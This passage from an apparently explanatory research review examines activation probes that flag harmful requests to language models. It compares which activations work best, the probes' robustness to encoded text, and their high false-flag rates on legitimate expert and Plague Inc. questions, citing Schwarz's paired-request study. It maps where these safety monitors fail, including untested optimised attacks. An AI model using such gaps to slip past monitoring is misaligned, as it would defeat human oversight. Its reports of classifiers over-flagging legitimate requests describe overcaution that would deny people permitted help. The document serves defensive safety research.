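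The residual stream may still contain the information despite these gains. The new probe reads every layer, so it could in principle subtract one layer's residual stream from the next to get a_ℓ + m_ℓ, though it couldn't separate the two parts that way. Some of the gain may come from easier training, since the residual stream at each layer includes everything that earlier layers added, and a new contribution may be small by comparison.

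The choice of activations probably also makes the probe look slightly too good compared with the classifier. The team used MLP outputs in chemistry and attention outputs elsewhere because these worked best, and the comparisons they report between the two kinds of activations use the test sets. A loss of 12 points would remove most or all of the probe's lead over the classifier in chemistry on Llama.

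Other studies also support trying these outputs. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes on attention outputs averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 89% for probes on the residual stream. On data from other sources, the figures were 65% and 60%. *Detecting What Queries Seek* (2026) uses MLP outputs to decide when to intervene in a model's processing, arguing that they reflect the intent of a request more explicitly.

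No single choice is best for every model and subject, and researchers still build probes on the residual stream. The November 2026 probe by Alfano and colleagues uses it, first passing the activations through a small trained network.

He and colleagues also found that a probe keeps working on encoded text once the model can read the encoding. They didn't test attackers who optimise their prompts against the probe.

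### Long expert conversations

The new probe still does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. He et al. explain that sustained technical discussion can produce consistently high scores that resemble those from malicious planning. Neither of their changes handles this well, because top-K pooling still has plenty of high-scoring windows to select and the variance penalty has little effect when scores are uniformly high.

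Most of the probes also failed on harmless questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Much of the wording in these questions resembles a harmful request, because a player may ask how to make a disease spread faster or overcome a cure. Averaging over more tokens doesn't help if the probe wrongly scores most of them as harmful.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them with unchanged thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. Each pair contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The probes detected 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

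The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes did. Passing a test of alarming vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that a probe will rarely flag experts' legitimate requests. Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations. They flagged no more than 21% of the legitimate requests but detected only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

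Training on the pairs worked much better. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, new probes had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training. Probes trained on one collection of pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections. The activations therefore contain information that separates legitimate requests from harmful ones on the same topic, and probes can learn to use it when they are trained on such pairs.

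However, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.955 after the same kind of training. The paired requests still differ in wording, so even these results don't show that a probe has learned to recognise intent. They do suggest that developers should collect realistic expert conversations and closely matched harmful requests before expecting a new pooling rule to solve the problem.
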